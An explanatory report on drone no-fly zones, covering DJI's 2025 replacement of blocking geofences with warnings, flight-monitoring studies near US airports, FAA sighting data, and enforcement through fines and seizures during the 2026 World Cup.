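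On 9 January 2025, while the Palisades Fire was burning in Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a Santa Monica parking structure to look at the damage. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Canadair CL-415 "Super Scooper", a firefighting plane supplied by the government of Quebec, with two crew members on board.

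The collision made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 centimetres) in the plane's left wing. The crew landed safely, and maintenance staff found the damage afterwards. The plane was out of service for at least three days, according to *Drone Pilot Who Crashed into L.A. Fire Bomber in January Sentenced* (Epstein, 2025). DroneXL (2025) reported that the collision also interrupted aerial firefighting for up to 30 minutes.

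The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs less than 250 grams but could still harm an aircraft. Drones that light may not have to broadcast Remote ID, so the FBI expected to trace the pilot by other means.

DJI's blocking zones were still in force in the United States on the day of the collision. The company replaced them with warnings four days later, so the withdrawal could not have caused the crash. Akemann's lawyers argued that he had relied on the drone's geofencing and that it had failed (DroneXL, 2026).

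It is unclear from the published accounts what went wrong. A DJI drone could enforce a new temporary flight restriction only if it received the data over an internet connection before the flight, according to a DroneXL article quoted in Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. If Akemann's app had not connected, the drone may have had no record of the fire zone. The geofence may instead have malfunctioned even with current data, or the drone may never have reached the boundary.

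Accounts differ on that last possibility. Federal prosecutors noted that the FAA had prohibited drone flights near the fires, and the U.S. Forest Service says the drone violated a temporary flight restriction. But Moore writes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the plane's path appears to have stayed outside the restricted areas. If so, even a geofence with perfect data would not have stopped the drone before it hit the plane. Moore dates the collision to 8 January, a day too early, so he may have examined the wrong day's flights or restrictions.

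The outcome in court did not depend on this question. The FAA pointed out that interfering with firefighting aircraft is illegal whether or not a restriction is in force, and Akemann pleaded guilty to one count of unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. In a letter to the court, he wrote that he had lost the drone's signal and then contact with it. KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025) reported that he accepted that flying near an active wildfire was irresponsible, whatever his intentions.

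On 15 September 2025 a federal judge sentenced the man who flew a drone into a firefighting plane during the Palisades Fire to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention. He also had to complete 150 hours of community service and pay about $156,000 in fines and restitution. Prosecutors had asked for two more weeks in prison, according to KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced*, although they found no sign that he had meant to hit the plane.

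### From blocking to warning

DJI began to withdraw its zones in Europe a year before the collision. In January 2024 it switched to official maps and warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. However, DJI reportedly kept its mandatory no-fly zones around UK airports, according to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*.

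On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its own US map with FAA data and turned the former Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones. When asked, the company confirmed that no location in the country remained blocked, including military bases, wildfires and the White House. Each drone kept the old blocks until its operator connected the app to the internet and accepted the update.

DroneXL (2025) cautioned pilots that unlocking a zone in the app did not give them the FAA's permission to fly there. Enhanced Warning Zones also had no height limit, even where the FAA probably set one. A pilot who confirmed one of the new warnings and flew on could therefore break the law without seeing another message.

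The zones were still advisory in May 2026. A safety filter that took its boundaries from DJI's Restricted Zones would have lost them in the same update, even if the proof behind the filter was sound.

### The dispute over the withdrawal

DJI defended the change by saying GEO had always been meant for education, not enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with GEO preventing drones from taking off, but it is consistent with what DJI had told customers since 2015, when it called GEO "advisory only" and left them responsible for checking the law. DJI never promised that a flight was legal if GEO didn't block it.

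DJI also argued that its old map confused pilots. The map's airport zones were based on an international standard and did not always match the FAA's airspace. That is a good reason to change the map, but it does not explain why drones should stop enforcing one. Blocking flights in all of the FAA's controlled airspace, however, would have produced many more unlocking requests, because that airspace covers far more land than DJI's bow-tie zones did.

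DJI's third argument was that the operator, not the maker, is responsible for where an aircraft goes. Welsh compared drones to Cessna aeroplanes, which do not stop their pilots from entering restricted areas. But a Cessna pilot needs a licence and many hours of instruction, whereas the newcomers for whom DJI designed the zones can fly a small drone within minutes of opening the box.

DJI also cited the lack of any legal requirement for geofencing, but it had argued against such a requirement in 2015, on the grounds that location alone is a poor basis for restricting drones. The absence of a law is therefore weak evidence that regulators thought the zones useless. It helps explain why DJI felt at a disadvantage, since the company bore the burden of a safeguard that its competitors did not offer.

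Brendan Schulman, who had led the development of GEO as DJI's policy head and had since left the company, opposed the withdrawal. He called it a "remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" and expected it to most affect pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. He also wrote that there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety.

In 2015 Schulman had called strict geofencing "the wrong approach" in most cases. The two statements are compatible because GEO blocked flights by default but let people with a reason to fly unlock many of the zones. The 2025 change removed the default block.

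Adams said the no-fly zones gave police time to find pilots and talk to them before their drones took off. While protecting restricted airspace, his team "dozens and dozens of times" detected DJI drones whose pilots kept switching them off and on, apparently puzzled that the motors would not start. Once a drone is flying, the options include jamming its signal or bringing it down, which can endanger other aircraft, radio users and people below.

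This is one person's recollection, and Adams now works for DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment and benefits from fear of unauthorised drones. But his point about delay runs against his employer's interest, because it credits a free feature with work that customers might otherwise pay for. He also conceded that the zones had never made flights impossible, since a pilot could always get a code or modify the drone. A block that delays a pilot by ten minutes can still be useful if a police officer is five minutes away.

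DJI and its critics also disagreed about what should replace the blocks. The company said Remote ID gave the authorities the tools to enforce the rules. Adams doubted that owners of older drones would comply and warned against relying on it alone. Remote ID can help police find a pilot, but it does not prevent a drone from taking off.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Moore noted that the announcement came ten days after the US Department of Commerce had taken a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any connection and said it had planned the update months earlier. The European rollout, which began a year before the announcement, supports DJI's account.

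Europe is less useful as evidence that the change was safe. DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" there but did not publish a study to support the claim. If the company did keep its blocks around UK airports, the British experience cannot show what happens when such blocks are removed. It does suggest that DJI could have kept the block on the narrow rectangles around US runways and shown warnings elsewhere. Most roof inspectors would then have needed only the FAA's approval, while a newcomer's drone would still not have started beside a runway.

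## Where drones flew when zones blocked them and when zones only warned

The dispute over DJI's withdrawal is partly about whether pilots stay out of zones that block flights more than zones that only warn. Radio receivers on the ground can help answer this because they record where drones fly even when nobody complains.

### Nineteen days in Tampa

Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, compared the two kinds of zone in Tampa, Florida. They used an AeroScope, a DJI receiver that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller. It records the positions of both, as well as the drone's altitude and speed.

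The receiver stood on the roof of a commercial building for 19 days in February and March 2018 and logged 320 detections. The researchers discarded 50 that had no location and 12 logged while the receiver's owner had it elsewhere for a demonstration. The remaining 258 came from 77 drones, nearly all within six miles of the roof. The researchers then plotted the remaining detections on DJI's map of its zones.

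| Zone | Effect | Detections | Share of 258 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Blocking | 0 | 0% |
| Authorization | Blocking | 2 | 0.8% |
| Enhanced Warning | Warning | 129 | 50% |
| Warning | Warning | 227 | 88% |

The counts overlap because one detection could lie in several zones.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that a geofence keeps drones out only if it restricts the flight in some way. Judging by their figures, the restriction may not need to be severe, since only two detections came from Authorization Zones, which pilots could unlock without waiting for DJI's staff.

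The altitude records also suggest that blocking works. DJI's software capped flights at 1,640 feet (500 metres) but let pilots exceed the general legal ceiling of 400 feet. Drones exceeded the legal ceiling in 47 detections, and the highest reached 1,606 feet, just under the cap. The cap applied everywhere, so the location of the zones cannot explain this result. However, few drones came near the cap.

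### Other explanations for the empty zones

Wallace and colleagues did not adjust for the size of the zones. If the Restricted Zones contained 1% of the places where people wanted to fly and blocking had no effect, the chance that none of 77 drones would appear in one is 0.99⁷⁷, or 46%. If the zones contained 4% of those places, the chance would be 0.96⁷⁷, or about 4%. Finding no drones there is strong evidence that blocking worked only if the zones contained at least about 4% of the places where people wanted to fly. The calculation uses 77 drones rather than 258 detections because one owner tends to fly in the same few places.

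Demand may have been lower than that. Few hobbyists want to film a runway, and fewer can get onto an air base to launch a drone. The receiver's records are weak evidence that hardly anyone tried. Fifty detections had a maximum altitude of zero, which is what a drone would show if its owner switched it on but didn't take off. A drone that was blocked from starting its motors in a Restricted Zone could have left the same kind of record, but none of the fifty came from one of those zones. However, a zero may also be a missing reading, and pilots who had been blocked before may have learned to stay away.

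The high share of flights in Warning Zones doesn't prove that the warnings failed, because the receiver recorded only pilots who flew, not those who read a message and decided not to. Suppose 94 of every 100 planned flights were in Warning Zones and the message stopped half of them. That would leave 47 flights inside the zones and six outside, so 89% of the remaining flights would still be in Warning Zones. The 88% that Wallace and colleagues observed is therefore compatible with a warning that stops half the flights planned in those zones.

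The 50% in Enhanced Warning Zones is a share of detections, so it doesn't show that half of the pilots ignored a warning. The average drone was detected more than three times, and a battery change or a building in the way could cause one flight to be recorded as several. Some pilots may also have had permission to fly there, which the team did not check.

DJI's warning zones around three downtown heliports had a radius of only a tenth of a mile (160 metres) and were not always centred on the helipads. A pilot could fly a drone close to a landing helicopter without receiving a warning.

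The AeroScope also detected only DJI drones, which then made up about 72% of the market. Other makers' drones could have crossed the Restricted Zones without appearing in the data. The results come from one city in 2018, when DJI still used the circular airport zones it began to replace later that year.

The Tampa results suggest that blocking worked better than warning, but they cannot show how much better. The blocking result is also more relevant to learned controllers.

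### Altitude and permission at Daytona Beach

The FAA's facility maps divide the airspace around many airports into squares, each with a ceiling between 0 and 400 feet. A pilot can get automatic approval to fly below that ceiling through an online system called LAANC. These maps are separate from DJI's zones.

*Assessing sUAS Operator Flight Behavior & Potential Interference with Aviation Operations* (Robbins and Wallace, 2019) describes 13 days of AeroScope monitoring at Daytona Beach, Florida, in 2018. Of 177 flights, 38 (21.5%) went above the altitude ceiling for their map square. These flights were not necessarily illegal, because LAANC had not yet reached Daytona Beach and the researchers used the map only to judge risk. Some were still risky. One drone was 90 feet up and about 460 metres to the side of the approach path as an aircraft touched down.

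A follow-up at Daytona Beach in 2019 matched only 19 of 271 flights, or 7%, to an authorisation.

These figures concern altitude and permission rather than DJI's zones, so they cannot confirm the Tampa result. But they suggest that many pilots exceed a limit when the drone does not enforce it.

Robbins and Wallace proposed building the FAA's altitude ceilings into the geofence and putting an unlocking code in each LAANC authorisation, so that an approved pilot's drone would unlock without a separate request to the maker. DJI's customers would then not have had to apply twice, which later became one of the company's reasons for dropping its blocks.

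### A year of Remote ID signals

Later studies used Remote ID, which drones of any brand can broadcast. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports on A50, a project by ASSURE, an alliance of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The project's receivers, mainly in Indiana and Florida, collected data from November 2023 to November 2024, before DJI withdrew its blocks.

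Remote ID misses many drones. By April 2025, only about half of the drones registered for commercial use and 31% of recreational registrations had it. The team also could not place receivers at the large hub airports it most wanted to study, because access was restricted and the receivers had a short range.

The project recorded the altitude of 6,037 flights. According to Commercial UAV News' *The report that might explain the delay in Part 108*, 573 of them peaked between 400 and 500 feet and 781 went higher. Together these made up 22% of the flights, close to the 18% in Tampa six years earlier. Some were probably legal, since commercial pilots may fly above 400 feet near a tall structure.

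ASSURE also compared flights near three smaller airports with the FAA's facility maps.

| Airport | Flights in mapped squares | Position reports above the ceiling | Flights matched to a LAANC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 72% | 19% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 89% | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 38% | 32% |

A drone sends many position reports during a flight, so long flights count for more than short ones in the third column. The shares of flights above the ceiling were lower, at 48% in Daytona Beach and 26% in Terre Haute. Some of the unmatched flights may have had another kind of permission, such as the certificates that the FAA issues to public agencies.

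At Daytona Beach, the share of flights above the ceiling was more than twice the 21.5% recorded in 2018. DJI's blocking zones were in force during both measurements, so their removal cannot explain the rise. The use of different receivers may account for some of it.

ASSURE's receivers also covered one temporary flight restriction. From 11:45 a.m. to 2:15 p.m. on 24 July 2024, the FAA closed the airspace around part of central Indianapolis for a VIP visit. The receivers picked up two DJI drones during the closure, a Mini 4 Pro and a Matrice 30T. The researchers suspected that one was doing police surveillance. The other drone had a poor view of the protected site and did not seem to be part of the security operation.

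DJI's system could receive temporary restrictions, so a block may have failed to stop this second drone. But its pilot may have had permission and an unlocking code, or the drone may not have received the restriction. The FAA issued a notice with corrected times only two hours and 19 minutes before this part of the closure began, so a drone that last updated its map the evening before could have had the wrong times.

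In Terre Haute, the team found a flight that started at a fast-food restaurant, crossed a federal prison and continued over the county jail. DJI's map covered prisons, but the published description omits the drone's brand and whether the pilot had permission.

ASSURE predicted that ending DJI's blocks would probably increase flights into temporary restrictions and over prisons and other protected sites. The flights over such places show that some pilots want to go there, which supports the prediction. But some pilots already flew there while DJI was still blocking flights, which limits how much difference ending the blocks could make.

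### The 58% figure from 2025

A follow-up project, A83, extended the monitoring to November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that the project found 58% of drone operations were above the FAA's facility-map ceilings. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* calls the project's findings preliminary and describes the flights above the ceilings only as "a significant share".

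The 58% must be a share of the operations inside mapped areas, which is how DroneXL (2026) reads it. Only 39.1% of all operations took place inside those areas, and a drone outside them has no facility-map ceiling to exceed. On that reading, about 23% of all operations were above a ceiling.

DroneXL connects the figure to DJI's withdrawal of its old geofencing, which it argues prevented "exactly these kinds of incursions". The earlier data make this doubtful. In the last year of blocking, 203,131 of the 329,399 A50 position reports from Columbus, Daytona Beach and Terre Haute combined, or 62%, were above the ceiling.

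If A83 counted position reports, its 58% is slightly lower than the share in A50, but if it counted flights, 58% is much higher than the 37% for Daytona Beach and Terre Haute combined. Unmanned Airspace's account refers to "telemetry", which suggests position reports, but it also refers to operations, which could mean flights.

The locations also differ. DroneXL reports that A83 drew on 166 sensors at 64 locations, so even a clear change from the results at three small airports could reflect the choice of sites. DJI also based its blocks on its own map and never designed them to enforce the FAA's altitude ceiling for each grid square. The 58% figure is very weak evidence about blocking, though it is good evidence that pilots often fly too high near airports.

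### Airport sightings before and after January 2025

The FAA also publishes reports of drones near airports. It receives more than 100 a month from pilots, members of the public and the police, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. The table combines counts from three sources.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April–June | 554 | 617 | 601 |
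| July–September | 391 | 532 | |
| October–December | 355 | 304 | |

The counts for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 come from The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event*. The later counts for 2025 and 2026 come from Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026). The other 2024 figures are sums of monthly counts in Kashyap, Sharma and colleagues' *Analyzing Trends in UAS Altitude Deviations in the United States* (2025).

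Kashyap and colleagues describe their data as sightings above 400 feet, so their figures may be slightly too low for this purpose. Scientific American, for example, reported more than 400 sightings in the third quarter of 2024. The difference is small, because Kashyap and colleagues' monthly counts for 2024 add up to 1,614, and ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) gives the FAA's total as 1,674.

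Sightings peak in May and June, when the weather is good and the days are long, so the near doubling between the first two quarters of 2026 was mostly seasonal. A fair comparison is between the same quarter of different years.

On that basis, sightings rose by 26% in the first quarter of 2025, about 11% in the second and roughly a third in the third, then fell by about 14% in the fourth. ABC7 New York reported 1,859 sightings in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. In the first half of 2026 there were 919, about 11% fewer than a year earlier but 4% more than in the first half of 2024.

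This pattern does not fit a large and lasting effect of the withdrawal. Drones kept their old blocks until their owners installed the update, so any effect should have grown during 2025 and continued into 2026. Instead, sightings returned almost to their earlier level. Something else may have reduced sightings in 2026, such as the US ban on approving new foreign-made drones, which began in December 2025.

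Sightings had also varied widely while the blocks were in force. The monthly counts in Kashyap and colleagues add up to about 2,460 in 2021 and 1,710 in 2022, a 30% fall with no comparable change in DJI's zones. The rise in 2025 was much smaller.

More flying could explain most of the rise in sightings. Unmanned Airspace reports that LAANC authorisations from January to November 2025 were 9.2% higher than a year earlier. If flights grew at the same rate, sightings per flight rose by only about 2%.

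But authorisations are a poor measure of flights, as ASSURE found when it failed to match many of them. Registrations are inconclusive too, because commercial ones rose by 9% between April and November 2025 while recreational ones fell by 19%. The FAA's annual survey of registered owners, which samples up to 30 recreational and 30 commercial registrants in each county, might give a better estimate.

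Comparing drone sightings from year to year can be misleading. The US Forest Service recorded 218 over wildfires in 2025, against 125 in the previous seven years combined, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year*. However, 184 of the 218 were at the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles, which started before DJI removed its blocks. The other 34 are still nearly twice the earlier average of 18 a year, but the number of fires and the number of people watching for drones also change from year to year.

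AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports that crop-spraying pilots also encountered more drones in 2025. These pilots work mostly over farmland, where DJI had few blocking zones to remove, so the increase suggests that drone traffic or reporting was growing for reasons other than the removal of those zones.

### Reports of drones that nobody found

Public alarm about drones was high just before DJI changed its software, which could account for some of the 26% rise in sightings in early 2025. A sighting is a report from someone who thinks they saw a drone. In late 2024, people in New Jersey and neighbouring states reported large numbers of mysterious drones. Federal agencies concluded that these sightings included lawful drones but also aeroplanes, helicopters and stars, according to OPB's *Federal regulators prohibit drone flights in dozens of locations across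 New Jersey* (2024).

Pilots' reports of drones can also be wrong. In June 2026 an airline crew reported a possible drone while approaching Newark airport, but the FAA and the police found no evidence of one. Three days later, a pilot approaching John F. Kennedy airport reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet. Magill notes that an inspection found no damage to the aircraft.

The reported heights also raise doubts. Kashyap and colleagues cite an analysis in which 32% of sightings from 2020 and 2021 were above 4,000 feet, but only 2.3% of flights in ASSURE's Remote ID data went above 1,200 feet. Pilots in the air are more likely to notice a high drone than a low one, and ASSURE's data would not include drones without Remote ID. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the high sightings were balloons, birds or other aircraft.

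False reports can make a real change look smaller. If half of the 1,674 sightings in 2024 were mistaken and the number of mistaken reports stayed constant, an 11% rise in the total would mean a 22% rise in genuine sightings. The withdrawal is therefore unlikely to have had a very large effect, but the FAA's counts cannot rule out a moderate one.

Sighting reports also miss most drones. Around Daytona Beach, the FAA received five reports in the first nine months of 2024, while ASSURE's receivers detected 161 flights above the local altitude ceilings between February and August. Reports were not clearly more common in the places with the most drone traffic.

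Near misses with aircraft matter more for safety, but they were already common when zones blocked drones. Drones accounted for most near midair collisions at 30 US airports in 2024, according to Straight Arrow News' *Drones linked to most near midair collisions at 30 US airports*.

Collisions leave better evidence but are too rare for a comparison. The FAA told ABC7 New York that there were at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions from 2017 to April 2026, or about 1.8 a year. At that rate, four or more would occur by chance in about one year in nine, so even a year with twice the usual number would prove little.

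Local records can show who enters restricted airspace. Newsday obtained the 2025 incident reports for the area around an airport in Westhampton Beach, New York, and found estate agents' photographers and hobbyists among the operators. Keeping their motors from starting might well have stopped such people. But the sheriff's office stepped up its monitoring in January 2025, the month of the withdrawal, so an increase in its reports would not show that more drones were flying there.

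### Data that would isolate the effect of blocking

A good test would count DJI drones inside the former blocking zones before and after blocking ended, and compare the change with that in zones that only ever gave warnings. Suppose that before January 2025, 10 of every 1,000 DJI flights near airports entered a blocking zone and 300 entered a Warning Zone, and that the numbers then rose to 30 and 330. The 10% rise in the Warning Zones would reflect everything else that had changed, such as the season or pilots' habits. Dividing the threefold rise in the former blocking zones by 1.1 would leave an increase of about 2.7-fold that the end of blocking could explain.

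Other makers' drones would be a weaker comparison group, because more than 96% of the drones detected in A83 were DJI's.

ASSURE already has much of the necessary data. Its Remote ID records run from November 2023 through November 2025 and include each drone's position and serial number. Researchers would also need DJI's zone map from just before the change, with the exact boundaries at each airport. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% of flights, they would need about 2,300 flights in each period, and more if a few owners made many of the flights. The receivers would have to be close enough to large airports to cover their blocking zones, and A50 was weak in this respect.

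Researchers would then have to separate flights with permission from those without it. Before January 2025, a surveyor with FAA approval also needed an unlocking code to fly in a blocking zone. Afterwards, FAA approval was enough. An increase in such flights would be a benefit of the withdrawal. LAANC records would identify some of them, but the FAA would also need to supply records of its other authorisations.

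DJI has information that outside receivers cannot provide. Its update records could show when the blocks were removed from each drone, so researchers could compare that drone's flights before and after. This would be better than comparing early updaters with late ones, because owners who updated early may be more careful than others. Any logs of refused take-offs would show how many people tried to fly in a blocking zone and what they did next. Requests to unlock zones would show where demand was highest.

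Europe offers another comparison, because DJI switched three groups of countries there to warnings at different times over a year. If flights near airports rose in each group soon after its switch, but not in the groups still waiting, season and publicity would be unlikely explanations. The comparison would require data from receivers that were already running in several countries before 2024, and a separate analysis of any airports where DJI kept its blocks.

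## Enforcing no-fly zones by identification, fines and seizure

Since DJI removed its blocks, US no-fly zones have depended mainly on the police and the courts. The authorities close the airspace by law, use Remote ID or other sensors to find whoever is flying in it, and then fine or prosecute that person or seize the drone. The identification and penalties come after take-off, and mostly after the drone has entered the zone.

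### What Remote ID shows

A US drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts a message about once a second. The message contains a serial number or a temporary session number, the drone's position, height and speed, and the controller's location. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the controller's location. The message does not include the operator's name, so police must either go to the location it gives or match the number to the FAA's registration records.

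Remote ID uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and its range varies from a few hundred metres among buildings to a few kilometres in the open. The no-fly zone around a stadium has a radius of three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres). A city would need at least 31 receivers with a range of one kilometre to cover it, and more in practice because their coverage has to overlap.

Many registered drones do not have Remote ID, as the ASSURE figures showed. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt, and some owners of older drones have never fitted a module. An operator who intends harm can also leave the transmitter off. Radar may still detect that drone, but police will not be able to use it to find the person flying the drone.

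### Fines and licence actions

The FAA has penalised few drone operators. *On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018) cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that the FAA acted against 518 operators from June 2007 to May 2018, a total that includes counselling and warning notices as well as fines and suspensions. There were 6,117 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights from February 2014 to April 2018. Even if all 518 actions had fallen in that shorter period, there would have been about one for every 12 reports.

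For 2025, the FAA (2026) announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations, as well as licence actions against eight pilots. The largest fine, for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire, was about half the current maximum of $75,000 per violation. Flying in the zones around World Cup sites can also bring separate criminal penalties of up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

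These numbers are small compared with the number of detected flights. ASSURE's receivers recorded 161 flights above the altitude ceilings at Daytona Beach in 2024, about nine times the number of operations for which the FAA announced fines nationwide. Some of those flights may have been lawful.

Penalties can also take a long time. A pilot who flew near the Super Bowl in February 2023 was fined in 2025, at least 22 months later. But the FAA revoked another pilot's licence within four months of a flight near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home.

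An FAA notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the steps that cause the delay. An investigator writes a report, managers review it, and the agency's lawyers check the evidence before proposing a penalty. Until January 2026 the FAA could skip most of these steps when an operator had been careless but was willing and able to comply. A bulletin of 21 January now requires legal action whenever a drone flight endangers the public, violates an airspace restriction or furthers another crime.

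That sends more cases into a slow process, so in April the FAA added a faster one called DETER. The agency sends the operator a violation notice offering a reduced fine or a shorter suspension. An operator who accepts has ten days to pay or hand over the licence, gives up the right to appeal and gets a violation record. DETER is open only to individuals with no earlier drone violation, and only at times and places the FAA selects. It excludes flights involving weapons, drugs or other crimes, and flights in airspace restricted to protect the president.

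DETER shortens the time between identification and punishment, but the FAA still has to know whom to send the notice to.

### The 2026 World Cup

The United States enforced no-fly zones unusually intensively during the men's football World Cup, from 11 June to 19 July 2026. The White House's *Federal Success Stories & Metrics* (2026) counts more than 250 temporary flight restrictions before, during and after the matches. According to *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (Shepardson, 2026), aircraft needed permission from air traffic control on match days to fly within three nautical miles of a stadium at heights up to 3,000 feet. Zones around fan festivals had a radius of one nautical mile and a ceiling of 1,000 feet.

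The table combines figures from Ryan's *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response* (2026), DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) and a House Homeland Security Committee page (2026).

| Period | Drones detected | Drones seized | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–16 June | 145 | 39 | Eight of the 11 host cities |
| To early July | 1,139 | More than 500 | Tournament sites nationwide |
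| To mid-July | Almost 1,600 | More than 700 | All 11 host cities |

The final total remained "more than 700", or about 44% of the detected drones, a far higher share than the FAA could reach with fines. If a pilot has a 1% chance of a $20,000 fine, a violation costs $200 on average, whereas a 44% chance of losing a $1,000 drone costs $440, before any fine.

The true seizure rate among violators would be higher than 44% if some of the detected drones had permission to fly, and lower if sensors missed some violators' drones.

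By early July, the FBI had seized more than 500 drones, while officials had stopped just over 300 in flight without force. Unless the two counts cover different sites, officers must have taken many of the others from their operators on the ground.

Prosecutors charged some of the pilots. DroneDJ's *700 drones confiscated during FIFA World Cup security operation* (2026) describes criminal complaints against four Houston residents over flights in June. Skores (2026) reported in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* that one Texas man facing charges had been trying to film a church. In Kansas City, there were 16 seizures and at least five federal criminal citations in the first week, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). Shepardson reported "several arrests" nationwide by 16 July. The White House's closing figures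 include no total for arrests or fines over drone flights, so it is unclear how many of the 700 operators faced either.

Most of them do not seem to have been dangerous. A co-founder of Airspace Link, whose software Kansas City used, told The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) that high-risk flights were "a small slice of the total" and that many more involved well-meaning pilots who had not checked for restrictions. Her company benefits from that account because it sells software for telling such pilots apart from threats. But *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, also found that very few of the seized drones belonged to malicious operators.

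The seizures are therefore weak evidence of deterrence. Federal agencies had publicised the bans and penalties for months, yet hundreds of people flew anyway, many apparently without knowing that they were in a closed zone. A larger fine can deter such people only by making pilots in general more careful to check for restrictions. Nobody knows how many pilots did check and decided not to fly.

### Staff, equipment and legal powers

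Before December 2025, no state or local officer in the United States could legally bring down a drone. Only a few federal agencies had that power, and they could not meet the demand. CSIS reports that since 2018 stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times.

The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, extended the power to trained state and local officers. The rules on training and equipment took effect only on 1 July 2026, nearly three weeks into the tournament. Until then, about 60 local officers, or five or six per host city, supplemented the federal teams. They worked under temporary federal authority after a two-week FBI course in Alabama.

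The federal government also awarded $250 million in counter-drone grants to the host states and the Washington area, or roughly $350,000 for each of the 700 drones seized. The cost per seizure should fall because the equipment can protect later events, but CSIS notes that the grants do not pay for upkeep after September 2028.

Host cities used radar, radio sensors and cameras to detect drones. They preferred to stop drones in ways that would not drop debris on a crowd. One system takes over the radio link and lands the drone at a chosen spot, and another catches it in a net and tows it away. Equipment from different agencies can interfere, so Kansas City put 17 agencies on a shared display, which also helped them recognise authorised news and police drones. Some other cities struggled to get their equipment working in time because a federal government shutdown had delayed their grants.

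Officials estimated that they had about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do. A drone flying at 15 metres per second takes just over six minutes to reach a stadium from the edge of a three-nautical-mile zone, which leaves time for a decision. A drone launched one kilometre from the stadium arrives in 67 seconds.

Enforcement on this scale is hard to extend to permanent or very large zones. *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the government restricted drones within one nautical mile of the US–Mexico border in October 2026. The border is more than 3,000 kilometres long, so most of it cannot have an interception team a minute or two away.

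### Proposed restrictions around critical sites

Congress told the FAA in 2016 to let the owners of sites such as power stations and refineries apply for drone restrictions. The proposed rule was originally due by March 2019, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Releases Section 2209 NPRM, Two-Tier Framework for Drone Restrictions*, but the agency did not publish it until May 2026. It later extended the comment period to 5 August and had not announced a final rule by early December.

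The FAA's *Designation-Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft* (2026) states that a restriction would be a legal designation and would neither create a physical barrier nor authorize the site's owner to set up a geofence. The agency expects law-abiding pilots to keep out, which would help police notice those who do not.

An owner would have to show that the site is vulnerable, document existing drone traffic and explain how the restriction would fit into the site's security plans. According to sUAS News, the site would also need equipment to receive Remote ID signals. An approved restriction would last up to five years.

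Commercial pilots and delivery companies could still cross a standard zone if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and spent as little time in it as practicable. Recreational pilots could not (DroneXL, 2026). A stricter type of zone would cover sensitive federal sites and some other sites facing credible threats. Most operators would need permission from both the responsible agency and the FAA to fly there.

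The FAA estimates that restrictions at about 9,000 sites would cost between $21 million and $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. This is cheap compared with the World Cup operation because the money would mainly cover paperwork, and none of it would go towards intercepting drones.

The zones would also be small, since they could not extend beyond the owner's property. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cross a site 150 metres wide in ten seconds, so the restriction would give guards almost no warning of an attack. A pilot could also legally film the site from just outside the boundary.

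FDD's *Designation-Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft* (2026), a comment from a national security institute in Washington, argues that the application requires too much proof of risks the government already recognises. It proposes that other airspace users should have to show why a restriction would harm them. That would protect more sites but close more airspace to people with ordinary reasons to fly, and the FAA has a legal duty to preserve the public's right of transit. Even FDD expects the main benefit to be fewer lawful and accidental flights over the sites, which would make the remaining flights easier to investigate.

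### Rules that require a warning or a block

European law also requires most new camera drones weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms to have geo-awareness alerts. The lightest class and many older drones are exempt. The United Kingdom has its own product classes and since January 2026 has required geo-awareness in many new drones.

DJI still shows a similar warning to pilots who fly its drones in the United States, but US law does not require it, so the company could withdraw its warnings as it withdrew its blocks. In Europe a maker can remove a block but has to keep the alert.

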